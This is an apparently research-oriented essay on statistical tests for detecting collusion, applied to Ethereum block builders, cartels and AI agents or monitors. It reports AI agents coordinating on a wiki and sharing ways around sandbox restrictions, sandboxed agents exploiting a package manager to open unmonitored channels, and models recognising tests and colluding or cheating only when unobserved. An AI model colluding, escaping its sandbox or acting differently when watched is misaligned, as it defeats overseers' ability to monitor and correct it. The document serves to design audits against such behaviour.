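Xu and colleagues measured this on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Firms called builders assemble transactions into blocks and bid to have their block added to the chain. The seller, called a proposer, normally takes the highest bid. Intermediaries publish the bids, and each builder keeps the same identity, so an outsider can follow the same bidders over thousands of rounds. The data cover 24 days, 77,684 bids and 39 builders.

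If the builders' residuals were independent, a threshold of about 0.026 would control false alarms across all pairs after 20,000 rounds. In the real market, the threshold has to be between 0.50 and 0.81 to flag only 5 percent of the pairs that Xu and colleagues treat as honest.

Observing more rounds does not lower this threshold, because it only makes the estimates of the honest pairs' true correlations more precise. To check this, Xu and colleagues took the 55 pairs with at least 3,000 rounds in common and recomputed their correlations from smaller samples of those rounds. The table shows the correlation that 5 percent of pairs exceed.

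| Rounds used | Real bids | Shuffled bids |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.910 | 0.153 |
| 300 | 0.902 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.898 | 0.050 |
| 3,000 | 0.893 | 0.028 |

Much of this dependence comes from operators that bid under several names, which is legal. One operator uses six names, and two names with the same operator typically have a correlation of about 0.91. Five pairs had correlations of up to 0.99 and almost never outbid each other for the lead. Colluders would behave the same way, so a screen for collusion would flag these pairs first, even though each pair belonged to a single operator.

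Xu and colleagues tried to clean the data by removing pairs of bidders with a known common operator, which lowered the threshold to 0.81. Also removing pairs that submit bids at nearly the same time, which may indicate shared infrastructure, lowered it to 0.50. It is unclear how much the first step helps, since they also report a calculation in which identifying operators lowered the threshold only from 0.916 to 0.905. The timing filter accounts for most of the reduction, but they assume, without showing it, that bidders who submit together are linked, and if some are real competitors, 0.50 is too low.

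They also tried to subtract whatever the builders had in common by removing the five strongest patterns of shared variation, which accounted for 86 percent of the variance. The observed value fell only to 0.825, while the value for shuffled bids rose from 0.114 to 0.233. The adjustment therefore increased chance correlations without removing most of the real ones.

The threshold still limits what a coalition can take. A coalition that spreads out its submissions to look like separate bidders has to keep its correlation below about 0.50 instead of 0.905. Xu and colleagues estimate that this cuts its effect on the seller by half or slightly more:

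| Coalition size | Seller's loss at a correlation of 0.905 | Seller's loss at 0.499 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92% | 0.46% |
| 3 | 4.34% | 1.81% |
| 5 | 10.56% | 4.57% |

Five colluders could therefore take more than 4 percent of the seller's revenue without being flagged. They could instead submit together and pass the timing filter, but they would then look like one operator using five names rather than independent competitors.

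These results come from one unusual market, and its builders do not run language models. Xu and colleagues say that they connect the auction data to their experiment with language-model bidders only by argument. In that experiment, agents on different models were almost independent. A group of AI agents could have a much lower threshold. The Ethereum threshold may also be too high, because the calculation treats every pair without a known link as honest, and some of those pairs may be colluding.

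### Counting decision-makers

Since colluders and a single operator with several names leave the same trace in these data, Xu and colleagues propose asking how many independent decision-makers a market contains. They measure this with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the bidders' shares. Here a bidder's share is how often it holds the leading bid. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally large bidders that would produce the same concentration. One day of bids gave these results:

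| How bidders are counted | Bidders | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every name separately | 40 | 0.0655 | 15.3 |
| Names with a known common operator merged | 23 | 0.2277 | 4.4 |
| Names with highly correlated bids merged as well | 20 | 0.2782 | 3.6 |

A seller who believes 40 bidders are competing is in roughly the same position as a seller facing four. The correction is similar to the one for Kohli's nine judges, whose votes were equivalent to about two independent votes.

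Correlation is fairly good at finding names that share an operator. A random pair of names with the same operator was more correlated than a random other pair 95 percent of the time. But the 24 known pairs came from only six operators, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 75 to 99 percent. Correlation also makes serious mistakes when used alone. At one setting, it split one operator's five names into separate groups and merged two operators that together held 17.5 percent of the leading bids.

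The operator labels are also uncertain. Xu and colleagues could identify an operator only from blocks it had won, so they had labels for 24 of 48 builders. Over the full 24 days, the labels covered only 9 of 39 builders because those data contain few of the winning blocks, so the counts rest on one day.

Counting suits a seller or an operator of AI monitors who mainly needs to know how much independent judgement a group provides. The operator can respond to a low count by adding different monitors, without proving that anyone colluded. Counting is less useful for deciding whom to punish. An operator of AI agents also has an advantage over a market regulator, because it usually knows which agents run on the same model and needn't infer this from their behaviour.

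### Agents that used a wiki as a message board

In mid-2026, thousands of AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models began posting on a small German wiki while working on timed web-research tasks. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, on collusion.wiki, describes about 18,000 posts in which the agents shared answers and ways around the restrictions on their sandbox, the closed environment they were supposed to work in. The investigators, from a group called the Nightingale Collective, use "collude" to mean working together to do better on a task by means the developers never intended.

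The posts leave little doubt that the agents coordinated, so the wiki's public edit log is a rare opportunity to try a statistical test on deployed agents when the answer is already known. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) examined pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours, reasoning that if agents were coordinating, more of these pairs than expected should come from two different agents. Murtuza counted such pairs, then shuffled the agents' names across the edits 2,000 times, recounting after each shuffle.

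The p-value of 0.0005 was meaningless because of how the program built its list of pairs. It kept only pairs with two different authors, so all 2,286,667 pairs were between different agents before the test began, and shuffling could only lower that number. The real count was higher than in every shuffle, which gave the smallest p-value possible with 2,000 shuffles.

A page with four edits, by agents A, A, B and C, shows the problem. The edits form six pairs, five of which have different authors. If the auditor lists only those five, the real count of listed pairs with different authors is five out of five. After the author labels are shuffled, the two edits labelled A are equally likely to be any of the six pairs. Five times out of six they are a pair on the list, and the count falls to four. The real count can therefore never be lower than a shuffled one, whatever the agents did.

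Murtuza noticed the error because the number of pairs between agents equalled the total number of pairs. The corrected test listed every pair of nearby edits regardless of the agents' names. It also excluded eight general pages that almost every visitor edits, such as the front page, and agents with fewer than five edits. Of the 27,162 remaining pairs, 24,052 (88.6 percent) were between different agents. Every shuffle had more such pairs, so the edits clustered within agents rather than across them. The result was the same when the minimum was one, three or ten edits per agent.

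Yet the messages show open coordination. Murtuza counted 4,320 edits, 31.6 percent of the total, that used the agents' own vocabulary for passing on information, such as "relay", "cohort" and "timer". One example reads "R3 confirmed, urgent status request for next cohort." An earlier search for ordinary words such as "message" and "reply" had found only 33 such edits. A word list can't establish that each message helped another agent, but the log also shows that agents using 53 names restored pages that the wiki's volunteer moderator had deleted.

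The test missed the coordination because it picked up ordinary editing sessions instead. Agents often edited one page several times in a row while building long lists of links, which produced many pairs of edits by the same author. Coordination could also hardly have raised the share of pairs with different authors, though ordinary sessions could easily lower it, because two randomly chosen edits would have different authors more than 99.8 percent of the time if the 606 agents in the test had been equally active.

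An auditor must therefore choose a statistic that the suspected coordination would change but ordinary behaviour would not. On the wiki, agents asked for help and others replied. A better test might compare how often a different agent edits a page soon after a request for help with how often this happens after other posts on that page. To set the threshold, the auditor could shuffle which posts count as requests without changing the order of the edits, which would keep editing sessions intact.

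The auditor should also choose which rows and pairs to include without using the quantity under test. Murtuza's first test broke this rule by selecting pairs based on their authors. Imhof's most successful test selected contracts based on who won them, which is a milder violation.

The log is incomplete, which would be a problem for even a well-chosen statistic. Fortune (2026) reports that the investigators later found that agents had tried other sites before and after the period covered by their original report. The names are also unreliable, since agents chose their own and some impersonated the moderators. One agent may therefore appear as several columns in the auditor's table, or several agents as one column.

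The developer has better data for a test of independence because it can record the answers agents submit as well as what they post. If one agent posts a wrong answer and others copy it, they will all make the same unusual mistake. The developer could compare these shared mistakes with those agents make without access to the wiki.

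## What happens to the tests when samples are not independent

On the wiki, an agent's next edit often depended on its last one, and this was enough to mislead Murtuza's test. Tests of mutual independence have the same weakness. They assume that rounds are i.i.d., and when that is false, agents that are not coordinating can fail them. The assumption can fail in several ways:

| What happens | Assumption it breaks | Effect on honest agents |
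|---|---|---|
| Agents remember earlier rounds | Rows are independent of one another | Slow swings in two agents' outputs line up by chance |
| All agents change together, for example after a model update | Rows have the same distribution | The shared change looks like correlation |
| Agents read one another's earlier outputs | Rows are independent of one another | One agent's column depends on another's past |
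| The auditor tests repeatedly and stops at the first alarm | The number of rows does not depend on the data | One of the many tests raises an alarm by chance |

When agents read earlier outputs, the effect on the tests depends on how strongly outputs are correlated from round to round. Suppose agent 2 always repeats agent 1's output from the previous round. The two agents' columns are then uncorrelated within rounds if agent 1's outputs are independent from round to round, but have a correlation of 0.9 if agent 1's outputs have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9.

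Repeated testing raises the false alarm rate even when the rows are i.i.d. For a statistic that behaves like a running average, ten evenly spaced tests at the 5 percent level give a 19 percent chance of at least one false alarm. In *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing*, Podkopaev, Blöbaum and colleagues (2022) ran a kernel test on independent normal data at twelve sample sizes from 50 to 600. A single test at any one size stayed within its stated false alarm rate, but testing at every size as the data grew exceeded it.

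### How memory produces false correlations

Suppose each agent's residual follows a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), with φ = 0.9, meaning that each residual is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise. High scores will then probably stay high for several more rounds. Over 100 rounds, each agent's scores go through only a handful of these slow swings, so those of two unconnected agents can easily line up.

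The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Scale both agents' residuals to have mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is then roughly the average of the n products of their residuals. Because the agents are independent, each product has mean 0, and two products that are ℓ rounds apart have covariance $(\phi\phi')^{\ell}$, where φ and φ′ are the two agents' autocorrelations. The variance of the average is therefore

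$$\frac{1}{n}\left[1+2\sum_{\ell=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{\ell}{n}\right)(\phi\phi')^{\ell}\right]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\phi\phi'}{1-\phi\phi'}.$$

Tonini, Chiaromonte and Giovannelli (2024) prove both versions in *ARMAr-LASSO*, building on Bartlett's 1935 work. With φ = φ′ = 0.9, the product φφ′ is 0.81 and the approximation gives 1.81/0.19 = 9.53 times the i.i.d. variance, so the standard deviation is about 0.31 instead of 0.1. A normal variable with that standard deviation has a 12.5 percent chance of falling outside the maximum test's threshold of ±0.474. Among 19,900 pairs of honest agents, we would expect about 2,500 to cross the threshold, compared with 0.05 if the rounds were independent.

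The approximation somewhat overstates the effect for 100 rounds. The exact sum is 9.08 instead of 9.53, which lowers the count to about 2,300. A sample correlation also subtracts each agent's average over the same 100 rounds, which removes part of the slowest swings and lowers the standard deviation to about 0.27 and the count to roughly 1,600. A false alarm is still practically certain. Using ranks barely helps, because the ranks of such a series have an autocorrelation of 0.89.

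The sum test is far more fragile. With 200 agents and 100 rounds, an autocorrelation of about 0.1 in every agent gives it an even chance of a false alarm. An auditor could not detect an autocorrelation this weak in one agent's record, because the estimate from 100 rounds has a standard error of 0.1. Averaging the estimates from 200 independent agents reduces the standard error to 0.007, so the auditor should check the group's average autocorrelation. The test in *Testing for Serial Independence via Auto Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2026) checks a single series at several lags for non-linear dependence over time, which autocorrelation can miss.

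The two agents' autocorrelations appear in the variance formula only as a product. If either agent's outputs are independent from round to round, the product is zero and the other agent's autocorrelation does not affect the variance. An auditor can use this by making one of the two columns random.

At φ = 1 the series becomes a random walk, and more data no longer help. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (Ernst and Huang, 2023) compares this with the case below φ = 1, where the correlation between independent series approaches zero as they grow longer. Between independent random walks, the variance of the correlation approaches 0.24, so correlations of 0.5 are common however long the auditor watches. Udny Yule called these "nonsense correlations" in 1926. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) shows that Spearman's and Kendall's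 coefficients vary less but do not approach zero either. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) reports the same problem for distance correlation, which detects non-linear dependence.

### Why shuffling fails and what can replace it

Shuffling each agent's column gives the wrong threshold for agents with memory, because it breaks up the slow swings along with any link between the agents. In the example, correlations have a standard deviation of 0.1 in the shuffled tables and about 0.27 in the real table, so the real table looks extreme even when nobody is colluding. *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton, 2014) gives this explanation for the excess of false positives when researchers shuffle time series. For distance correlation between independent random walks, the probability of a false alarm from shuffling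 approaches 1 as the series get longer.

One remedy is to adjust the sample size for the lost information. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* describes a method that estimates the variance of the correlation from the two series' autocorrelations. The effective sample size is then one plus the reciprocal of that variance. With the exact variance above, the example's 100 rounds carry about as much information as 12 independent ones. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019) explain in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* that brain researchers need such corrections for correlations between regions in a scan. For an auditor with 200 agents, the correction makes coordination harder to detect because it raises the maximum test's threshold from 0.474 to above 0.9.

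Tonini and colleagues instead fit a time-series model to each variable and use the residuals, the part the model fails to predict. If the model is right, the residuals are independent from round to round, but those of colluders that share a fresh signal each round are still correlated with each other. This preserves much more power than shrinking the sample size, but an auditor has to fit 200 models to 100 rounds each, and the sum test is sensitive to small amounts of remaining autocorrelation.

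An auditor can also randomise while keeping the swings intact. Block permutation cuts each column into blocks of consecutive rounds and shuffles the blocks. The blocks must be long compared with the agents' memory, but there must also be many of them. With blocks of 20 rounds, shuffled tables in the example reproduce about 90 percent of the true standard deviation, but each column has only five blocks, which can be arranged in 120 ways. Another method shifts each column by a random number of rounds and wraps the end around to the beginning. *Kernel-based joint independence tests for multivariate stationary and non-stationary time series* uses such shifts to test many series jointly with dHSIC.

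The wild bootstrap leaves the rounds in order. For a correlation, the auditor multiplies each round's product of residuals by a random weight $W_t$ and recomputes the average, many times over. Chwialkowski and colleagues suggest weights that change slowly:

$$W_t=e^{-1/L}\,W_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-e^{-2/L}}\;\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is standard normal noise and L sets how many rounds a weight persists. Neighbouring rounds get similar weights, so the products keep their short-term pattern. But the weights are as often negative as positive, so the average is centred on zero even if the agents collude. In the example, L = 20 again reproduces about 90 percent of the spread. A threshold 10 percent too low is a minor error for one pair, but it matters more for the largest of 19,900 correlations.

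Chwialkowski and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate of the kernel version approaches its stated value and that its power approaches 1. They describe the corresponding power result for shifting as an open problem. Their proof covers two series observed for a long time, so it does not automatically extend to 200 agents over 100 rounds.

These repairs also work only if the series are stationary, meaning their statistical behaviour does not change over time. A model update can change it. If an update halfway through the log raises every agent's output by a quarter of a standard deviation, every pair gets a correlation of about 0.015, and the sum test will usually raise an alarm. An auditor who knows the date of the update can subtract each agent's average separately before and after it, and shuffle only within each period. Gradual drift has no single date at which to split the log, and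 on a short log it is hard to tell from a slow signal that colluders share.

### Independence given the shared history

If agents read one another's outputs, no method of shuffling is enough, because their columns really are dependent. The auditor has to test a different null hypothesis. Let $H_t$ be the shared history, which contains the task in round t and everything on record before the agents acted on it. The conditional null hypothesis is that, in every round,

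$$P(X_{t1}\le x_1,\ldots,X_{tp}\le x_p\mid H_t)=\prod_{j=1}^{p}P(X_{tj}\le x_j\mid H_t).$$

This hypothesis allows agents to remember, imitate one another and change over time, as long as they act separately in the current round. Podkopaev and colleagues test a version of it for two streams of data. Their example is daily temperatures in European cities, which follow the same seasons but could still fluctuate independently from day to day.

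Conditioning on the shared record, like subtracting its effect, misses any coordination the agents arrange through the record. For example, two monitors might openly agree in round 10 to approve the submission in round 11. Given the record, each is certain to approve, and two certain events are independent. Auditors therefore have to read the record as well as test the outputs.

### Testing by betting

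An auditor can test the conditional null hypothesis by placing imaginary bets against it. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each round, stakes part of it on a bet that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. Growing wealth is evidence against the hypothesis.

Suppose two monitors should agree half the time under the null hypothesis. An auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and repeatedly bets a fifth of the current wealth on agreement at even odds, so the wealth rises by 20 percent when the monitors agree and falls by 20 percent when they disagree. Under the null hypothesis the bets are fair, so the expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. This is because, if the auditor stops on reaching 20, the expected final wealth is still no more than 1, and it is at least 20 times the probability of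 reaching 20.

An alarm at 20 has a false alarm rate of at most 5 percent over the whole audit, even if the auditor looks after every round and stops at any time. Earlier rounds may influence later ones, because each bet only has to be fair given what came before.

Now suppose the monitors actually agree in 60 percent of rounds. The logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

$$0.6\log 1.2+0.4\log 0.8=0.0201$$

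per round. Since log 20 is 3.00, the wealth reaches 20 after about 150 rounds, though the time varies widely by chance. To search all 19,900 pairs, the auditor can run a separate bet on each and raise the alarm level to 20 × 19,900 = 398,000, whose logarithm is 12.89. The same pair then takes about 640 rounds. A test with a fixed number of rounds and the same correction would need about 520 for an even chance of detecting the pair, so the freedom to stop early is fairly cheap.

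If every bet is fair given the same shared history, the auditor can do at least as well by averaging the wealth of all 19,900 bets and raising an alarm when the average reaches 20. A single pair whose wealth reaches 398,000 is enough to trigger the alarm, and several moderately successful bets can trigger it sooner. The same method works for triples. If all votes are fair coin flips, betting everything on a perfect XOR triple doubles that bet's wealth every round. After 25 rounds, it passes the 26,268,000 that one triple needs to trigger the alarm when the auditor averages over all 1,313,400 triples.

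Podkopaev and colleagues use the same 60–40 example to show that the best stake is a fifth of the wealth. Staking two-fifths sends the wealth to zero in the long run, even though the monitors agree more often than they should. Staking one-tenth is safer and takes about 200 rounds. The auditor doesn't know the rate of agreement in advance but can adjust the stake using earlier rounds, as long as they fix each bet before seeing its outcome.

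Rose and colleagues recommend this approach for monitoring collusion and give a recipe for converting p-values into bets. An auditor could run a combined test on each batch of tasks and multiply the wealth by

$$\frac{1-p+p\log p}{p\,(\log p)^2},$$

where p is the batch's p-value. A p-value of 0.5 multiplies the wealth by 0.64 and one of 0.01 multiplies it by 4.45, so two batches at 0.01 bring it to 19.8, just short of an alarm. Each p-value must itself be valid given the earlier batches. Betting therefore solves the problem of repeated testing, but it does not repair a test that ignores memory within a batch.

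### What the auditor must know about each agent

The bet on agreement is fair only if the monitors would agree half the time when acting independently. That holds if at least one of them rejects with probability exactly one half, given the history. If both reject 70 percent of submissions independently, they agree 58 percent of the time, and the auditor's wealth would reach 20 after about 250 rounds without any collusion.

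For other probabilities, the auditor can bet on residuals. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the predicted probabilities that monitors 1 and 2 reject, given the history, and record their votes as 1 or 0. With a stake of one-fifth, each round multiplies the wealth by

$$1+0.8\,(X_1-q_1)(X_2-q_2).$$

If the monitors act separately, this bet has an expected value of 1 whenever either prediction is exactly right. If both are wrong, the bet is off by the product of the two errors. For example, if the auditor predicts 50 percent for both monitors and the truth is 55 percent, expected wealth grows by 0.2 percent per round. The guaranteed limit on false alarms then rises from 5 percent to about 7 percent over 150 rounds and 18 percent over 640. According to *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting*, most earlier sequential tests of conditional independence need one of these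 distributions to be known exactly.

Henzi and Law (2023), in *A Rank-Based Sequential Test of Independence*, consider i.i.d. pairs of outputs with unknown marginal distributions. They prove that if an auditor bets on the raw outputs after every round, and the bets are fair for every independent pair of agents, the auditor's wealth can never rise.

Podkopaev and colleagues avoid this limit by betting on two rounds at a time. They compare the real pairs of outputs with the pairs formed by swapping the second agent's outputs between the two rounds, which are just as likely if the agents are independent. The test allows for drift as long as the two agents' distributions do not both change between the two rounds of a bet, so one model update can invalidate at most one bet. But for agents with memory, their proof requires that neither agent respond to the other's output from the first of the two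 rounds, and that at least one agent's two outputs be equally likely in either order, given the earlier rounds. Two agents with an autocorrelation of 0.9 fail the second condition.

Henzi and Law bet on ranks instead. They replace each new output with its rank among that agent's outputs so far, add a little randomness, and scale the result to lie between 0 and 1. If the agents are independent, the pairs of ranks spread evenly over a square, so the auditor divides the square into cells and bets that the next pair will land where earlier pairs have been most common. Like the variance formula, one version of the test remains valid when one agent's outputs depend on its earlier ones, as long as the other agent's outputs are i.i.d.

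### Designs that create valid samples

An auditor usually cannot know how agents with memory will behave in each round. But an auditor who controls the tasks can create the randomness the tests need, unlike a regulator studying a finished auction.

The simplest design uses isolated copies. The auditor reruns an agent on the recorded history of a round, with no private channel to other agents, and bets that the original output matches a second agent's output more often than the copy's does. If the agents act separately and the channel makes no difference, the original and the copy are interchangeable, so the bet is fair even if nobody knows the agent's probabilities. In the 60 percent example with fair votes, running one copy per round brings the auditor's wealth to 20 in about 300 rounds, twice as many as when the probabilities are known.

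*Beyond the Transcript* (2026) uses a similar comparison in simulated auctions. In its "blocked" control runs, cartel agents keep their goal of suppressing bids, but their private messages to one another do not arrive. This separates the effect of the private channel from that of the goal.

If the auditor gives the copy the original's private messages, the copy will repeat whatever signal those messages carried, and the bet will have no power. If the auditor withholds them, the copy may also differ from an honest agent that used its private notes for a legitimate purpose. Copies that always give the same answer are useless too, because they never differ from the original. Isolated agents are also not necessarily independent of one another. Xu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.053 between separate deployments of one model.

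Isolation can also fail. Rose and colleagues mention an incident in which sandboxed agents exploited a weakness in a package manager to open unmonitored channels to one another. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) distinguishes closing the channel that a system's designers provided, which an auditor can verify from the design, from detecting coordination through any remaining channels, which is probabilistic.

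The auditor can address autocorrelation by running the whole group several times, erasing every agent's memory between runs, and treating each complete run as one sample. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* describes the corresponding test for two species in repeated laboratory trials. The test compares the correlation between the two species in the same trial with the correlation between one species in one trial and the other species in a different trial. Slow swings and any drift that repeats in every trial affect both correlations equally. Treating each run as one sample reduces the sample size, since 2,000 rounds in runs of 100 give only 20 samples.

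Resets cannot guarantee that the runs are independent. An agent can leave notes outside its memory, as the agents on the German wiki did, and a model update between runs changes the distribution. Agents can still imitate one another within a run.

The strongest guarantee comes from randomising the tasks separately for each agent. Suppose the auditor prepares two versions of every code submission, with the flaw in different places, and flips a separate coin for each agent to decide which version it reviews. The auditor then bets, at even odds, on whether agent 2's vote will match agent 1's coin. Memory, drift and a shared base model cannot make this bet unfair, because each side of the coin has a probability of exactly one half given everything that came before. The auditor therefore doesn't need to know anything about the agents or assume that their behaviour is stationary.

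If agent 2's vote depends on agent 1's coin, information about agent 1's version has reached agent 2 during the round. If the vote matches the coin in 60 percent of rounds, a test of one chosen pair would again raise an alarm after about 150 rounds. Searching all 200 agents would take about 675 rounds, because the auditor must check both directions for each pair. The design detects only this flow of information. It would miss colluders that derive their votes from a secret key and the submission's number, because they don't need to learn which version the others received and their votes would be unrelated to the coins.

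Randomising the order of the tasks can expose that kind of collusion. Each agent works through the same submissions in its own random order, without seeing the others' work, and the auditor then matches the outputs by submission. If the residuals contain no effect of the submission, this is equivalent to shuffling each honest agent's column at random. Memory and drift no longer coincide across agents, and the original thresholds for rank correlations are valid again. Agents that collude on particular submissions remain correlated, but the reordering also removes the correlation between agents that coordinate by the clock. The design requires a batch of tasks that can wait, so it does not suit a live auction, where every agent has to bid in the same round.

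## Agents that change their behaviour because they are tested

Autocorrelation gives the auditor the wrong threshold, which better resampling or a better design can correct. Deliberate adaptation is a different problem because the observed rounds no longer resemble the unobserved ones, even if the threshold is exactly right for the observed rounds.

Rare coordination causes a mild version of this problem. Suppose two agents coordinate in one round out of 1,000, at random. The probability that a 100-round audit contains at least one such round is

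$$1-0.999^{100}=9.5\%.$$

The auditor would need about 3,000 rounds to raise the chance of observing a coordinated round to 95 percent. Even then, one coordinated round hardly affects the tests. If two agents give their highest output in the same round of a 100-round sample, their Spearman correlation rises by about 0.03, but the maximum test's threshold for 200 agents is 0.474. Agents that match once in 1,000 rounds and are otherwise independent have a long-run correlation of 0.001. The auditor would need about 2.7 million rounds for an even chance of detecting that correlation in one pair chosen beforehand.

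If agents coordinate only when they believe nobody is testing them, and they are always right, more audit rounds don't help. The agents don't coordinate in any audited round, so the test's power equals its size.

### Cartels that know the regulator's tests

Economists have studied the same problem in cartels. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) models firms that bid repeatedly for public contracts and know which tests the regulator will run. The lowest bid wins each contract, and all bids become public afterwards. On a fixed date, the regulator tests the bids from the last M auctions. A firm that fails faces an investigation and an expected penalty.

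A badly chosen test can help a cartel. Suppose two firms have no costs and the highest permitted bid is 1. If both bid 1, each wins half the time and earns ½ per auction on average. A firm that bids slightly less wins the auction and earns almost 1, but its rival then retaliates and profits fall to zero. Firms that value the next auction's profit at less than half of this one's will undercut, so they can't sustain a cartel.

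Suppose the regulator penalises every firm if the winning bid ever jumps, because a jump may mean that a cartel has formed or collapsed. Undercutting starts a price war, which makes the winning bid jump, and both firms pay the penalty. If the penalty is large enough, neither firm will undercut, so the regulator has made the cartel stable.

### Tests that honest firms pass

Ortner and colleagues avoid this with "asymptotically safe" tests. They call a firm competitive if each of its bids is the most profitable for that auction, given how the other firms bid. A test is asymptotically safe if every competitive firm passes with probability at least 1 − G(M), where G(M) shrinks to zero as the number of auctions M grows. This must hold in every economic environment the regulator considers possible, even if all the firm's rivals collude.

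Safe tests do not create new collusive equilibria, meaning arrangements in which no firm gains by deviating. A firm that leaves a cartel and competes will almost certainly pass the test, so the cartel cannot use the regulator's penalty as a threat. Ortner and colleagues prove that, as the test date and M grow, any equilibrium under a safe test approaches one that is possible without the regulator.

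One safe test checks how often a firm loses very narrowly. A competing firm that often lost this way could win many more contracts by bidding slightly less. Suppose preparing a bid costs at least 3 percent of the maximum price, in line with estimates for Californian highway contracts. A competing firm should then lose by less than 0.3 percent of that price in at most about 10 percent of auctions. If the regulator flags only firms that do so in more than 30 percent of auctions, the false alarm rate is provably at most 13.5 percent after 100 auctions and 0.03 percent after 400.

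This test can also make some cartels collapse. In an example with two identical firms, the cartel earns most when both bid the maximum price, which produces constant ties. Avoiding the ties lowers the cartel's profits, and firms that were barely patient enough to collude then profit more by undercutting.

Under safe tests, the surviving cartels have adapted to pass. In equilibrium the tests rarely flag collusion, so a pass could come from either competing agents or an adapted cartel.

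### Missing bids in Tsuchiura

Ortner and colleagues find signs of such adaptation in about 400 auctions that the Japanese city of Tsuchiura held between 2007 and 2009, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion. Regulators often look for bids that are suspiciously close together, as in the Swiss screens. In Tsuchiura, almost no bids were close to the winning one, and few winning bids were close to the maximum price.

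A gap just above the winning bid is itself suspicious, because the winner could have asked for slightly more and still won, and a competing firm would have done so. A test for missing close bids is therefore safe too. A regulator can run it alongside the test for narrow losses, since a firm that competes will almost certainly pass both.

Ortner and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. They cite another explanation, in which the gap arises because a mediator coordinates the cartel's bids. The gap could then exist even if the cartel had no regulator to avoid.

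### Is there a safe test for AI agents?

Ortner and colleagues consider Bajari and Ye's test of independence safe if firms' costs are independent once the regulator has accounted for public information. They do not consider the exchangeability test safe, because a cartel's bids could make an honest outsider fail it.

Honest AI agents that share a base model don't act independently, so more data makes the independence test more likely to raise a false alarm. Calibrating the test on honest runs holds the false alarm rate at 5 percent. Setting the threshold above the highest correlation between any honest pair would eliminate false alarms, but the test would then miss any collusion that produces a weaker correlation.

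The tests for narrow losses and missing bids do not transfer easily either. They assume that an honest firm never misses an easy profit, but Xu and colleagues' honest bidders missed more profit than the colluders did. The bet on separate coin flips for each agent is probably the nearest equivalent to a safe test, because the auditor can lower the test's false alarm rate as data accumulate, even if the agents share a base model. But it detects only information that passes between agents during a round.

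An auditor can also combine a safe test with an unsafe one. If an alarm requires an agent to fail both, the combination is safe whatever the unsafe test is. An auditor could therefore use a correlation test to select groups for closer study, and penalise only agents that also fail a safe test.

### Do penalties work on agents?

A firm has reason to weigh the profits of collusion against the fine because it keeps the profits and pays the fine, but an AI agent may not keep profits or pay fines. If several companies run the agents, a regulator can fine the companies, which can then choose different models or supervise their agents better. Ortner and colleagues' reasoning could therefore apply to the companies even if the agents ignore penalties.

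Collusion among agents also depends less on threats than a cartel does. An agent that does not care about future rounds cannot be deterred by a later penalty or kept in a cartel by fear of retaliation, but it can still coordinate because of an instruction or a shared base model.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports experiments in which telling agents that someone would monitor their behaviour, their thoughts or both generally reduced collusion only slightly. In one case, agents with an implicit prompt to collude did so significantly more when told that their thoughts would be monitored, although their written reasoning looked no more collusive. Because a warning is not a penalty, this is only indirect evidence about deterrence.

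OpenAI describes an internal model that sometimes reasoned, during reinforcement learning, about how its actions might shape future models. In some cases it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and in others it noticed the risk and went ahead anyway. Unlike a fine, training changes the agent itself. If developers train agents on the verdicts of a collusion test, they reward any behaviour that passes, whether it is honest or undetected collusion.

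### How well models recognise tests

Agents can adapt to a test only if they can tell when they are in one. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of ordinary use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three closed-source families.

Suppose the models' scores for both kinds of transcript are normally distributed with equal spread. A model with an AUROC of 0.89 could then recognise 81 percent of evaluations while mistaking 19 percent of ordinary tasks for evaluations. If two colluders with this ability always agreed on whether they were being tested, and matched each other's outputs exactly whenever they thought they were not, their correlation would be 0.19 in audits and 0.81 in ordinary use. Among 200 agents, the maximum test would need about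 600 rounds of auditing to have a 50 percent chance of detecting them, but only a few dozen rounds of ordinary use.

This probably overstates the danger from the models in the benchmark, because they read whole transcripts and answered a direct question. An agent working on a task may never consider whether it is being tested. But newer models appear to use this awareness more. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety report published with the model. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that the model internally treated a situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. It found them in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little information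 about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment using a task designed to tempt models to cheat. When a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The result is tentative and comes from a single task.

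Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests.

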